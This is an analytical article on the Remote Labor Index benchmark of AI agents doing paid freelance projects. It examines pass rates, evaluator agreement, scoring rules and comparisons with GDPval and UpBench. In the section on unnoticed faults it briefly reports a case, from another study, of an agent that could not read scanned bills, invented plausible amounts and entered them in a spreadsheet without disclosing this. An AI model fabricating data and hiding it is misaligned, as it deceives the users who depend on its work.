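The highest score in July 2026, 15.8%, corresponds to about 38 passes by one agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, more than all the agents in the original study combined. The Center for AI Safety's July announcement gives no new agreement figure and doesn't mention whether anyone audited the passes or took a new sample of the failures. Brand and Burnham had noted in February that the number of judges in later evaluations was not stated. The leaderboard still describes a majority vote of three judges, but it also still gives the original study's 94.4% agreement figure, so the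 description may be out of date.

A new agreement figure would be more useful than the old one. With an individual pass rate of 16%, two evaluators would agree by chance only about 73% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be about 0.79 after correcting for chance. If agreement had fallen to 85%, the corrected figure would still be about 0.44, and the evaluators could be more consistent after that correction even though their raw agreement was lower.

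### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI began publishing reviews of AI benchmarks in October 2026. Stewart (2026) introduced them in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, as an auditing initiative that would provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. A review can label a benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed." Epoch AI's page for the Remote Labor Index has the label "Not enough info."

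Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use similar words for four other cases in which Epoch AI lacked enough information for a verdict, so the label is not a finding that RLI is unreliable. The newsletters don't specify how much information a benchmark must provide, and the RLI page doesn't explain what is missing. Possible reasons for the label include the private projects and the lack of detail about the evaluators.

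Outsiders can re-judge deliverables only for the 10 public projects, which are too few to show much about how often agents pass. An agent that scores 2.5% would most likely pass none of them, and an agent that scores 15.8% would pass one or two.

The researchers could publish some of the missing information without revealing the projects or helping AI models prepare for the test. Readers could calculate the corrected agreement and count the split votes from a table of each evaluator's ratings, with code numbers in place of names and project titles. The researchers could also publish the number of evaluators, their fields and the number of passes that the audits overturned.

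## The October 2025 scores and the faults evaluators recorded

Manus came first in October 2025 with six of 240 projects passed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two. Mazeika and colleagues published the results as percentages. The table converts these back into numbers of projects and adds "dollars earned", the combined price of the projects each agent passed.

| Agent | Developer | Automation rate | Projects passed | Dollars earned |
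|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | $210 |

The counts are out of 240 because the two-decimal rates on Scale AI's leaderboard fit that total, not the 230 private projects.

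Agents next to each other in the table differ by one project or none. GPT-5's place also depends on its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. The researchers tried GPT-5 in two scaffolds and reported the better result in the main table. It passed four projects when it worked by typing commands, but only two, the same as Gemini, when it operated a virtual desktop with a mouse and keyboard. That two-project difference is as large as the gap between GPT-5's score in the main table and first place.

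The agents also did the work at different times. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How much could be chance

A different set of 240 similar projects would probably have given Manus a slightly different number of passes. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that variation could be. With few passes, a suitable formula is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of projects and *z* is 1.96:

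(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.025 and *n* = 240, this gives a range of about 1.2% to 5.3%, or roughly 3 to 13 projects. The range accounts for luck in the choice of projects and in how the single attempt at each one turned out, but not for wrong verdicts by the evaluators.

On 30 October 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard showed the top automation rate as "2.50±0.00", with a note below that there was no confidence interval. A reader who missed the note could easily take the zeros to mean the score was exact. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their Elo scores by recalculating them on 100 random resamples of the projects, and they could have done the same for the automation rate.

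Chance could even explain the gap between first and last place. All the agents attempted the same projects, so only projects that one agent passed and the other failed help show which is better. The evidence for Manus would be strongest if it passed both of the projects Gemini passed and four others. If the two agents were equally good, each of those four projects would be as likely to favor one as the other. All four would then favor the same agent one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125), and researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance. The results are good evidence that every agent's success rate was close to zero, but very weak evidence about which agent was best.

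### Why the dollar ranking is different

Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth $422 more in total. GPT-5 also earned more than Grok, even though it passed one fewer project. The automation rate counts every project equally, while the dollar measure gives a $1,000 project ten times the weight of a $100 one.

This makes the dollar measure very sensitive to the largest projects. The most expensive one cost $22,500, about 16% of the $143,991 total. An agent that passed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4%, the lowest in the table, but would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

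Manus's six passes were worth an average of $287, less than half the mean project price. A few very expensive projects raise that mean, so six projects chosen at random would usually average less than it too. The low average therefore doesn't show that the agents could do only cheap jobs. Gemini's two passes were certainly small jobs, worth $210 together, but two projects are too few to show a pattern. The averages are also approximate, because passing one of the few projects without a price adds nothing to an agent's earnings.

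One of the dollar figures may be a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues list $858 for both Grok 4, which passed five projects, and the desktop version of GPT-5, which passed two. Many freelancers gave round prices, so two different sets of projects could have the same total, but a copying error is also possible. Such an error would affect Grok's place in the dollar ranking but not the automation rates.

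Nobody paid the agents, and "dollars earned" leaves out the cost of failed attempts. An AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, so 240 would cost about $560. That is less than the $1,720 value of Manus's passes, but a client would also have to find the six good deliverables among the 240. At the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable, one person would need about 46 hours to check them all.

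### What was wrong with the failed work

To find out why agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults described in the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations into four categories. A deliverable could fall into more than one category.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made from basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
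| Incomplete or malformed work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, files in the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one 3D view to the next |

Few people would dispute that a reasonable client would reject work with many of these faults. For example, a client who ordered an eight-minute video and received eight seconds has one-sixtieth of the work. A robotic voice-over in an animation is more a matter of judgment, since some clients might tolerate it if the rest were good.

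The four shares add up to 113.7% because some deliverables had more than one kind of fault. If every deliverable in the analysis had at least one fault, as the researchers' description implies, then at most 13.7% had more than one kind. Even if all of that overlap was between missing work and unusable files, the two clear-cut kinds of failure, about 40% of the deliverables had at least one of them. If those two categories didn't overlap, the figure was about 53%.

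Around half of the deliverables had a fault that a client with no expertise could find by opening the files and checking them against the brief. For another 32% to 46%, poor quality was the only recorded fault. Those results depended more on what the evaluators considered professional work, although a child-like drawing would fail by almost any standard.

The small overlap is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's statement, when it announced the results, that a failed project often had several of these faults at once. Its example was the ring redesign, which it described as both amateurish and inconsistent. Both accounts could be true, because evaluators stopped at a critical flaw and could leave other faults unrecorded, so the percentages may be too low.

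The categories also have no obvious place for work that is complete and consistent but wrong. For example, some agents drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. The researchers define inconsistencies as differences between the deliverable's own files, so they may have counted these plans under poor quality. Scale AI separately described the ring agent's failure to use the client's picture as a failure to follow the brief, which isn't one of the four categories. It is therefore unclear how often agents misread or ignored their instructions.

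Mazeika and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 400 evaluations, which are only a fraction of the number needed to judge 1,680 attempts. Some may also concern the same deliverable, since several people judged each one. Even if all 400 were separate deliverables chosen at random, the 45.6% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Poor quality would probably still be the most common fault, but corrupted files and inconsistencies are close enough that their order could be reversed. The researchers don't break down the faults by agent or type of work, so readers can't tell whether, for example, Manus failed for different reasons than Gemini.

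### What passed

The successful deliverables were mostly audio and images, along with some writing and data work. In audio, agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also produced acceptable logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites and programmed interactive charts.

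One of Manus's passes was a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The client supplied pictures of recipes to include and asked for playful, seasonal designs that announced a "spooktacular" sale with 20% off everything and showed the coupon code SPOOKY20. Manus used an image generator, and evaluators judged the result at least as good as the freelancer's.

This was a much smaller job than the apartment project. The client wanted two still images, which did not have to match a 3D model or technical drawing. An evaluator could check the wording quickly, and many different designs would have counted as fun. But a misspelled coupon code would have made the advertisements useless, and the dishes had to be the client's own.

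Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a project that called for an interactive chart on a web page. Mazeika and colleagues write that simple visualizations like this, which require only code, were well within the agents' abilities but are a small part of remote work. The two failures they illustrate are both animation projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-minute film about tree care and GPT-5's earbud advertisements.

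From these successes, Scale AI concluded that agents were very good at creating things from a simple prompt but failed at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. The logos and sound effects fit this description, but separating a voice from a recording is editing, and the Halloween advertisements had to use the client's pictures. It fits the examples better to say that agents passed when the job was short and needed only one or two kinds of output.

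Even that conclusion is tentative. Several agents may have passed the same projects, so the 27 passes could come from as few as six projects. Mazeika and colleagues also don't report how many audio or logo projects the agents failed, so readers can't use their list to estimate how likely an agent was to succeed at a given kind of work.

### How people read the result at the time

Scale AI presented the 2.5% as reassuring, writing that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation and that AI's immediate effect would be to help workers rather than replace them. The score shows that the agents tested could not take over most of these projects on their own. The study doesn't show whether agents help workers, because nobody in it used one as an assistant. A single round of scores also can't show how soon automation might come, since that depends on how quickly the scores rise.

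Some of the press coverage was harsher. Landymore, in *A New Paper Tested AI’s Ability to Do Actual Online Freelance Work*, called the results "damning" and reported that no agent could perform more than 3% of the work. That figure is a share of projects finished to the required standard, and partly finished work doesn't count toward it. Landymore also gave the top earnings as $1,810, but the paper's figure is $1,720. The Daily Beast went further with the headline *Study Reveals AI Programs Are a Complete Failure at Workplace Tasks*, although agents had matched or beaten the professionals on a few projects.

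The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that agents could fully automate very few projects but showed signs of steady improvement. Those signs came from the Elo scores, which can register progress even among deliverables that all fail. Jason Hausenloy, one of the paper's authors, told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were not close to automating real jobs. In Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work*, Mazeika agreed about current models but said things could look very different in five years. By July 2026, less than nine months after the paper, the Center had recorded a top score more than six times as high as the paper's.

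Part of the difference may come from how the researchers ran the first test. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham thought that the original scores had probably understated what the models could do, because the agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software.

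## Why so few deliverables passed

A strict pass rule, hard projects, poor working conditions for the agents, or a lack of ability could have kept the October 2025 scores low. Mazeika and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. The only condition they varied while keeping the model fixed was the scaffold, and they did this only for GPT-5. The available evidence points mostly to a lack of ability, on projects that relied heavily on the kinds of work agents did worst.

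### One serious defect fails the project

To see how far the all-or-nothing rule alone could lower a score, take an invented project with ten essential requirements and an agent that meets each one 80% of the time. If the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting all ten is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

The agent would pass only about 11% of such projects. To pass half of them, it would have to meet each requirement 93% of the time. An agent that met each one 69% of the time would pass 2.5%, the same rate as Manus.

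A real project's requirements are not independent. In the World Happiness dashboard, an agent that misread the spreadsheet would probably get both the map and the second chart wrong, while an agent that read it correctly would have a good chance of getting both right. When faults cluster, more projects have none, so the pass rate is higher than the product of the individual success rates. If the agent always met or missed all ten requirements together, it would pass 80% of the projects.

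Requirements also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always met nine of a project's ten requirements but could build an acceptable 3D model, the tenth, only once in 40 attempts. It would meet about 90% of the requirements but pass only 2.5% of the projects. A more lenient rule would raise its score without making it any better at building 3D models.

Mazeika and colleagues report that AI deliverables often had glaring errors, and around half of those they analyzed had missing parts or unusable files. Strict judging was therefore probably not the main reason so few passed, since evaluators would then have seen many deliverables that only just failed.

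The agreement between evaluators also suggests that close calls were rare. When three evaluators split, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If 94.4% is the share of pairs that agreed, the evaluators split on about 8% of deliverables (5.6% × 3/2). Passing every deliverable with at least one favorable vote would therefore have raised the average automation rate from 1.6% to at most about 10%. Strictness could still explain some of the failures, because all the evaluators used the same definition and may have agreed to fail work that a looser one would have passed.

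A strict rule doesn't always produce scores near zero, either. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 322 real jobs from Upwork, their employer. They counted a job as complete only if the agent met every requirement that experts had marked critical or important. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs on its first attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.8% in RLI, even though the agents in UpBench had fewer tools, without web access.

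However, Yi and colleagues deliberately chose simple jobs. They also acknowledge that their requirements favored points that are quick to verify and did not fully capture taste or polish. The higher scores could come from the easier jobs, the less demanding quality standard, or both.

### The projects the researchers left out

RLI contains only projects that one person can finish remotely and that an evaluator can judge immediately in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 18 of Upwork's 64 categories. The table lists the exclusions most likely to have affected the score. The last column is an inference, because nobody tested the agents on the excluded work.

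| Excluded work | Example | Likely effect of the exclusion on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Work that requires contact with the client | Tutoring | Unclear |
| Work that requires a team | Project management | Probably raised it |
| Work whose results take time to judge | Search engine optimization | Unclear |
| Work that the viewing software could not display | Back-end and desktop software | Probably lowered it |
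| Writing that AI could often do already | Content Writing | Lowered it |

Language models are good at conversation, so they might have done relatively well at tutoring. But a client who changes the request halfway through creates a difficulty that the RLI projects don't have. The models would probably have done badly at project management, because it involves coordinating other people over weeks.

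Search engine optimization aims to move a website up in search results. An agent could write the text for the pages, but the site's ranking also depends on what its competitors do. Leaving this work out of the index could have raised or lowered the share of deliverables that passed.

The researchers left out back-end software, which runs on a server and which an evaluator can't judge by looking at a page in a browser. Code was one of the agents' strengths, so they might have passed more of these projects than of the animations and 3D models. The researchers also left out most legal categories because the files contained personal information. Much legal work is text, which might have suited the agents too, but a mistake in a contract can be serious.

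Excluding Content Writing had the clearest effect on the pass rate. Mazeika and colleagues left out this category and related ones because AI could already do many of the projects in them, so those projects would have provided little information. They excluded only whole categories for this reason, not individual projects from other categories. The final set includes nothing from Upwork's Writing group, although some projects in other categories involved writing reports.

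*UpBench* gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. On its 43 writing jobs, the first-attempt success rate was 51% for Claude Sonnet 4, 14% for GPT-5 and 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If writing had made up a tenth of RLI and agents had passed it at these rates, GPT-5's score would have risen from 1.7% to 2.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score would have risen from 2.1% to about 7% if it did as well on writing as Sonnet 4, but it would still have failed more than nine projects in ten.

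The Remote Labor Index paper gives practical reasons for leaving out customer service, project management and live interaction, such as the need to interact with a client. It left out Content Writing because AI already did it well, so the exclusions did not all make the test easier. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, however, claims that the researchers left out the first three because they are even harder to automate, and that the 2.5% is "for the easy stuff."

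The projects that remained lean toward images, video, sound and 3D models. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the requirement that evaluators be able to see or hear the results. They also suggest that these projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details. Among the public projects, the professional reported spending 60 hours on the earbud animations and models, and a musical arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* took 30 hours.

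Whether an agent passed a project probably depended more on the kind of work than on the amount, although the agents tested in 2025 may have had more trouble with long projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a human and found that newer agents passed the long ones at least as often as the short ones. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person.

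### What the agents had to work with

The six agents worked under different conditions. Manus and ChatGPT agent are complete products, and the researchers ran them with their built-in tools. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, a scaffold in which a model works by typing commands. The researchers added separate AI tools to it for generating images, speech and video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a remote Linux desktop, where it could type commands or use a mouse and keyboard. The researchers tested GPT-5 in both OpenHands and the desktop.

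The desktop setup limited each session to one hour by default. People took a median of 11.5 hours on these projects, but agents usually work much faster. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with freelancers on 16 computer tasks and found that agents needed 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed. At that speed, an agent would need about 80 minutes for the median RLI project. This estimate is very rough because the two sets of tasks are quite different, but it suggests that an hour could have been too short for many projects.

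The one-hour limit is less likely to explain why Manus, the top scorer, failed 234 of the 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues mention the limit only for the desktop setup, which Manus did not use, so Manus may have had more time.

The agents also used little computing. Each deliverable cost $2.34 on average, less than half a percent of the mean price of the human work, and no attempt cost more than $30. Some agents may have run out of time, and others may have stopped because they wrongly thought they had finished. The researchers don't report how often either happened, so the low cost doesn't show whether more time or money would have helped.

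The paper comes closest to testing the effect of working conditions by running GPT-5 in two scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 1.7% in OpenHands and 0.8% on the desktop, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a computer desktop. But a difference of two projects could easily be chance, and the Elo scores were almost identical at 436.7 and 431.6. The paper also describes added image, speech and video tools only for OpenHands, so these could have contributed to its higher score.

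Video editing provides stronger evidence that scaffolds matter. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on choosing the clips that best matched a storyboard, with scores scaled so that 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.38 in one scaffold and 0.18 in another. A poor scaffold can therefore halve a model's score, but even the higher score was less than half the human editors' score.

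Brand and Burnham criticized the tools agents used in the original RLI setup. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a program for designing 3D parts, don't run on Linux, so agents on the desktop had to use less capable alternatives. In OpenHands, the instructions strongly encouraged agents to use the supplied video generator, and its flaws, such as inaccurate text, ended up in their deliverables.

The RLI team replied that it had since installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, still scored only about 4%, less than two percentage points above the previous top score. This is good evidence that the one-hour limit and missing software were not the main reasons for the low scores, although the agents still lacked programs that many professionals use.

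### No questions and no second draft

The instruction not to ask questions may have affected Manus most. Wang and colleagues found that Manus asked users for confirmation or for approval to continue more often than the other agents they tested. The complete briefs reduced the need for questions but left some matters of taste undecided.

The RLI agents never received feedback on their work, and *UpBench* shows how much one round of it can help. When an agent's first attempt failed, an expert commented on each requirement and the agent tried again. Depending on the model, between 18% and 23% of the retried jobs passed. If the same share of Manus's failures in RLI had passed after one revision, its score would have been at least 20%.

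The improvement on RLI would probably have been smaller. The *UpBench* jobs were simpler, and the experts told the agents which grading requirements they had missed. An ordinary client might say only that an animation looks amateurish, which gives an agent much less guidance. Feedback would have helped most with mistakes that are easy to describe and correct, such as a missing source file or a video in the wrong format.

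Allowing a revision would also have slightly changed what the test measured. Someone would have had to inspect the draft and explain what was wrong with it, so the agent would not have done the whole job alone. But clients do this for freelancers too, and a fair comparison would give the agent about as much help as the freelancer received. The researchers don't report how much help freelancers received.

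### Faults the agents did not notice or could not repair

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes. The problem was worst in projects where someone has to look at, listen to or use the result, such as architecture, websites and games. One client wanted a browser game called *Mega Merge*, in which objects fall into a box, bounce slightly and merge when they match. Dropping and merging had to make different sounds. An agent can look for errors in its code without running the game, but it has to play the game to find out whether the bounces look right and the sounds play at the right moment.

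The Washington Post looked at several deliverables and found errors of this kind. AI versions of the World Happiness dashboard seemed adequate at first, but some countries had no data, text overlapped, and the legends had the wrong colors or none. In the earbud project, Manus did not make a 3D model, and the earbuds changed appearance from one clip to the next.

Telling an agent to check its work was not enough. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 extra instructions to take screenshots of its files, inspect them and look for errors in its code. It passed five projects, the same number as Grok 4, whose published instructions did not include this step. The extra instructions may have helped Sonnet a little, but the researchers report no run without them for comparison.

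Jason Hausenloy blamed two limitations when he spoke to The Washington Post. Agents lack long-term memory, which prevents them from learning from feedback over days or weeks, and they have poor visual understanding, for example of how an object would look when rotated. Poor visual understanding fits the failures much better. Memory matters in an ordinary job, but it explains little about RLI because nobody gave the agents feedback.

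Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their own comparison, which included Manus and ChatGPT agent. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual work such as designing a logo. A designer who moves a shape on the screen sees the result immediately, but an agent that draws the shape with code has to open the finished image and inspect it. The agents were often poor at interpreting what they saw. In one task, an agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

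Agents also have trouble fixing faults, even when told where they are. Cao and colleagues gave agents videos with one defect each, such as background noise or shifted colors, and asked them to repair it. Telling the agents where the defect was raised the average score of the five best combinations of model and scaffold by 13 percentage points, but the score remained far from perfect. The agents still struggled with repairs that require professional editing skills, including color grading and audio restoration. These models were newer than those in the original RLI study, so the earlier agents probably had at least as much trouble.

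The models' ability is hard to separate completely from their working conditions. Results improved when the Center for AI Safety later added a separate AI critic to inspect the work and request changes, so some of the unnoticed faults in 2025 may have been avoidable with a better setup. But in July 2026 the Center reported that three models with up to 24 hours per project scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, so most deliverables still failed after the researchers removed the tightest limits.

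### How often would another freelancer pass?

The researchers report no trial with a second freelancer, so the human pass rate under RLI's rule is unknown. The original freelancer's work can't be used to estimate it, because that work is the standard and would automatically match itself.

A competent second freelancer could fail often. If the two freelancers were equally skilled and evaluators always preferred one version to the other, the second freelancer would fail on half the projects under the strictest reading of the rule, which fails any work judged worse than the original. In practice, evaluators could call two versions equal and excuse minor flaws, so the pass rate would probably be higher. But if the original freelancers sent their best samples, a second freelancer could have trouble matching them.

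Mazeika and colleagues reasonably use the reference deliverables as the standard, since clients had paid for most of them and evaluators excused minor flaws in the AI's work that were similar to those in the references. But this doesn't show how often another professional would meet the standard on the first attempt. The original freelancer may have discussed the work with the client and revised it several times before finishing the reference deliverable.

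We don't know what share of the projects other freelancers would have passed, but in the 2025 scores the gap between them and the AI agents is large under any plausible assumption. If freelancers passed 90% of the projects, their rate would be 36 times Manus's 2.5%, and if they passed only half, it would still be 20 times as high. The assumption matters more for Fable 5, whose 15.8% would be less than a fifth of a 90% human rate but almost a third of a 50% one.

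In a separate study, Wang and colleagues hired three Upwork freelancers for each of their 16 tasks and scored both them and AI agents with the same automated checks. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Cao and colleagues had expert editors do the same video tasks as the agents. The editors scored 0.95 at turning long footage into short videos, and the best agent scored 0.30. At matching clips to a storyboard, the editors scored 0.81 and the best agent 0.38. Since even the editors lost almost a fifth of the marks on the storyboard task, the agent's score is better compared with theirs than with a perfect score. These tests give partial credit, however, so their results can't be used as a human pass rate on RLI.

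A small trial would be affordable. At the mean price of $632.60, hiring new freelancers for 30 randomly chosen projects would cost about $19,000, plus the cost of evaluation. If 24 of the 30 deliverables passed, the 95% confidence interval for the human pass rate would be about 63% to 90%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to tell whether competent freelancers nearly always meet the standard or fail it about half the time.

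## How other scoring rules rate similar work

Under the automation rate, a video that stops after eight seconds and a complete video with a robotic voice-over both fail. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to tell such deliverables apart, so they also gave each agent an Elo score. Elo scores come from chess, where a player's rating depends on their results and their opponents' strength. In RLI, each game was a comparison between two deliverables for the same project.

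### How the Elo scores work

Evaluators compared two AI deliverables, with the professional's work as a reference, and judged which was closer to something a reasonable client would accept and which had higher overall quality. They could also call the two equal. Only the judgment about acceptance counted unless both deliverables were good enough, in which case only the judgment about quality counted. Nearly all deliverables failed in October 2025, so the scores mostly reflect how close the agents came to finishing.

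The researchers compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They combined these results with the pass-or-fail verdicts, which compare each agent with the human, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the combined data. This model gives each competitor one rating, chosen so that the ratings together best fit all the results. The researchers fixed the human's rating at 1,000 and set the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated competitor.

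Manus scored 509, which is 491 points below the human. The human's odds of winning a comparison are therefore:

10^(491/400) ≈ 17 to 1

This gives Manus about a 5.6% chance of winning, with ties counted as half a win. The table shows the same calculation for the other agents.

| Agent (October 2025) | Elo score | Implied chance against the human | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
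| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenHands) | 436 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 (desktop) | 431 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

### Why 5.6% is not 2.5%

The automation rate counts a tie with the professional as a full pass, while Elo counts it as half a win, so the two percentages can differ. Manus's record against the human would be 3 out of 240 (1.25%) if all six of its passes were ties, and 6 out of 240 (2.5%) if all six were wins. Ties can therefore only make the Elo figure lower than the automation rate, so they don't explain why Manus's is higher.

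The joint fit gives Manus a single rating based on its results against both the other agents and the human. If Manus often beats the other agents, that rating may imply a better chance against the human than its six passes suggest.

But this probably isn't the whole explanation. In a standard Bradley-Terry fit that gives every agent's comparisons with the human equal weight, fitting the agents together can move individual ones up or down, but their average predicted result against the human has to equal their actual average. The seven ratings imply an average of 4.1%, while the actual average was 1.6%, so something else must have pulled the ratings closer together. Many programs for fitting these models penalize extreme ratings, which would have this effect, but Mazeika and colleagues don't mention a penalty. Their ratings are better evidence of how the agents compare with each other than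 of how far they are from the human.

### What Elo adds when nearly everything fails

Manus's Elo score is 98 points higher than Gemini's, so evaluators would be expected to prefer its work about 64% of the time. Their automation rates differ by only four projects out of 240. Elo can also use the other projects, because one failed deliverable can be closer to acceptable than another.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the Elo scores that agents are improving steadily and that newer models generally do better. The seven ratings in the table only weakly support this. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, but both rank below ChatGPT agent, from July, and Manus, which did most of its work in June. The agents also had different tools, so their ranking doesn't depend only on model age.

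An Elo score can't show how much of the work a client could use. An agent could gain 100 points without passing any more projects if its failed deliverables improved. Even a score of 1,000, equal to the human's, could correspond to different automation rates. An agent that tied with the professional on every project would score 1,000 and have an automation rate of 100%. An agent that won half the comparisons and lost the other half would also score 1,000, but its automation rate would be 50%.

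### GDPval: nearly half as good as an expert's

OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) a few weeks before RLI came out. *GDPval* reported that 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were as good as or better than a human expert's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on that test but passed 1.7% of the RLI projects.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy, including nursing, law, real estate and journalism. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. The scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public.

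The judges worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They ranked the deliverables without being told which came from an AI, and took more than an hour per comparison on average. RLI's evaluators knew which work was the AI's, spent 11.4 minutes on it and may not have worked in the field.

The blinding in GDPval was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style or content. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

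GDPval's judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. RLI's rate was higher, at 94.4%, but GDPval's results were far more evenly split, so its judges were less likely to agree by chance. If the human won 65% of the comparisons and there were few ties, chance would produce about 55% agreement. Corrected for chance, GDPval's agreement would then be about 0.36, at least as high as the likely values for RLI's pass verdicts.

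### Is it the rule or the tasks?

Neither team had the same deliverables judged by both methods, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule. But the rules are too similar to explain most of it, since both count a tie with the professional as a success. GDPval doesn't measure whether a client would accept the work, but this matters little if the AI has matched a professional whose work was acceptable.

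GDPval averages the judges' individual verdicts, while RLI takes a majority vote. Averaging would have raised the RLI scores slightly, since individual evaluators passed roughly 3% to 4% of the deliverables and majorities passed 1.6%. Judges who didn't know which work came from AI might have rated borderline work more favorably, but they would still have rejected the empty files and eight-second videos.

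The tasks differ much more. GDPval's public tasks took an expert a median of 5 hours, compared with 11.5 for RLI. Most GDPval tasks produce a single file, usually a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, although some involve video or design files. The judges rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed context from the instructions.

Task length seems to matter within GDPval. The models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But the newer agents that the Center for AI Safety tested on RLI in July 2026 passed long projects at least as often as short ones, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two tests' results.

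The kind of output probably matters more. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and check them before finishing, it looked at its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A page of a report is easy to check this way, but a still image can't show whether a game plays properly or a voice-over sounds natural.

### Work that loses but is still usable

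Patwardhan and colleagues also took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad its work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", where "catastrophic" meant that the work would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In about 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but worse than the human's.

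These ratings show how much the definition of success matters. Suppose that everything GPT-5 won was usable, along with the 71% of its losses that the second group of experts found acceptable or better:

39% + (61% × 0.71) ≈ 82%

The same deliverables would score 39% if they had to match the expert and about 82% if they only had to be usable. The 82% is probably too high, because the researchers did not recheck the wins, some of which would presumably have proved unusable too.

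RLI's three-point scale has no rating for "acceptable but subpar" work. Such work was probably much rarer in RLI in 2025 than in GDPval, but a test with GDPval's mix of work would lose a lot of information without that rating.

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had won or tied about 83% of comparisons with the experts. OpenAI also published a GDPval score for GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a newer model, gives scores on dozens of tests but not on GDPval.

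In the Epoch AI article, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI systems and counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The systems failed every task. One task was to analyze some data and write an article about it. Claude Opus 4.5's draft looked fine at first, but it had so many problems with style and facts that Ho would rather have started again.

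### Two-thirds of a rubric

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the tasks as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results with rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

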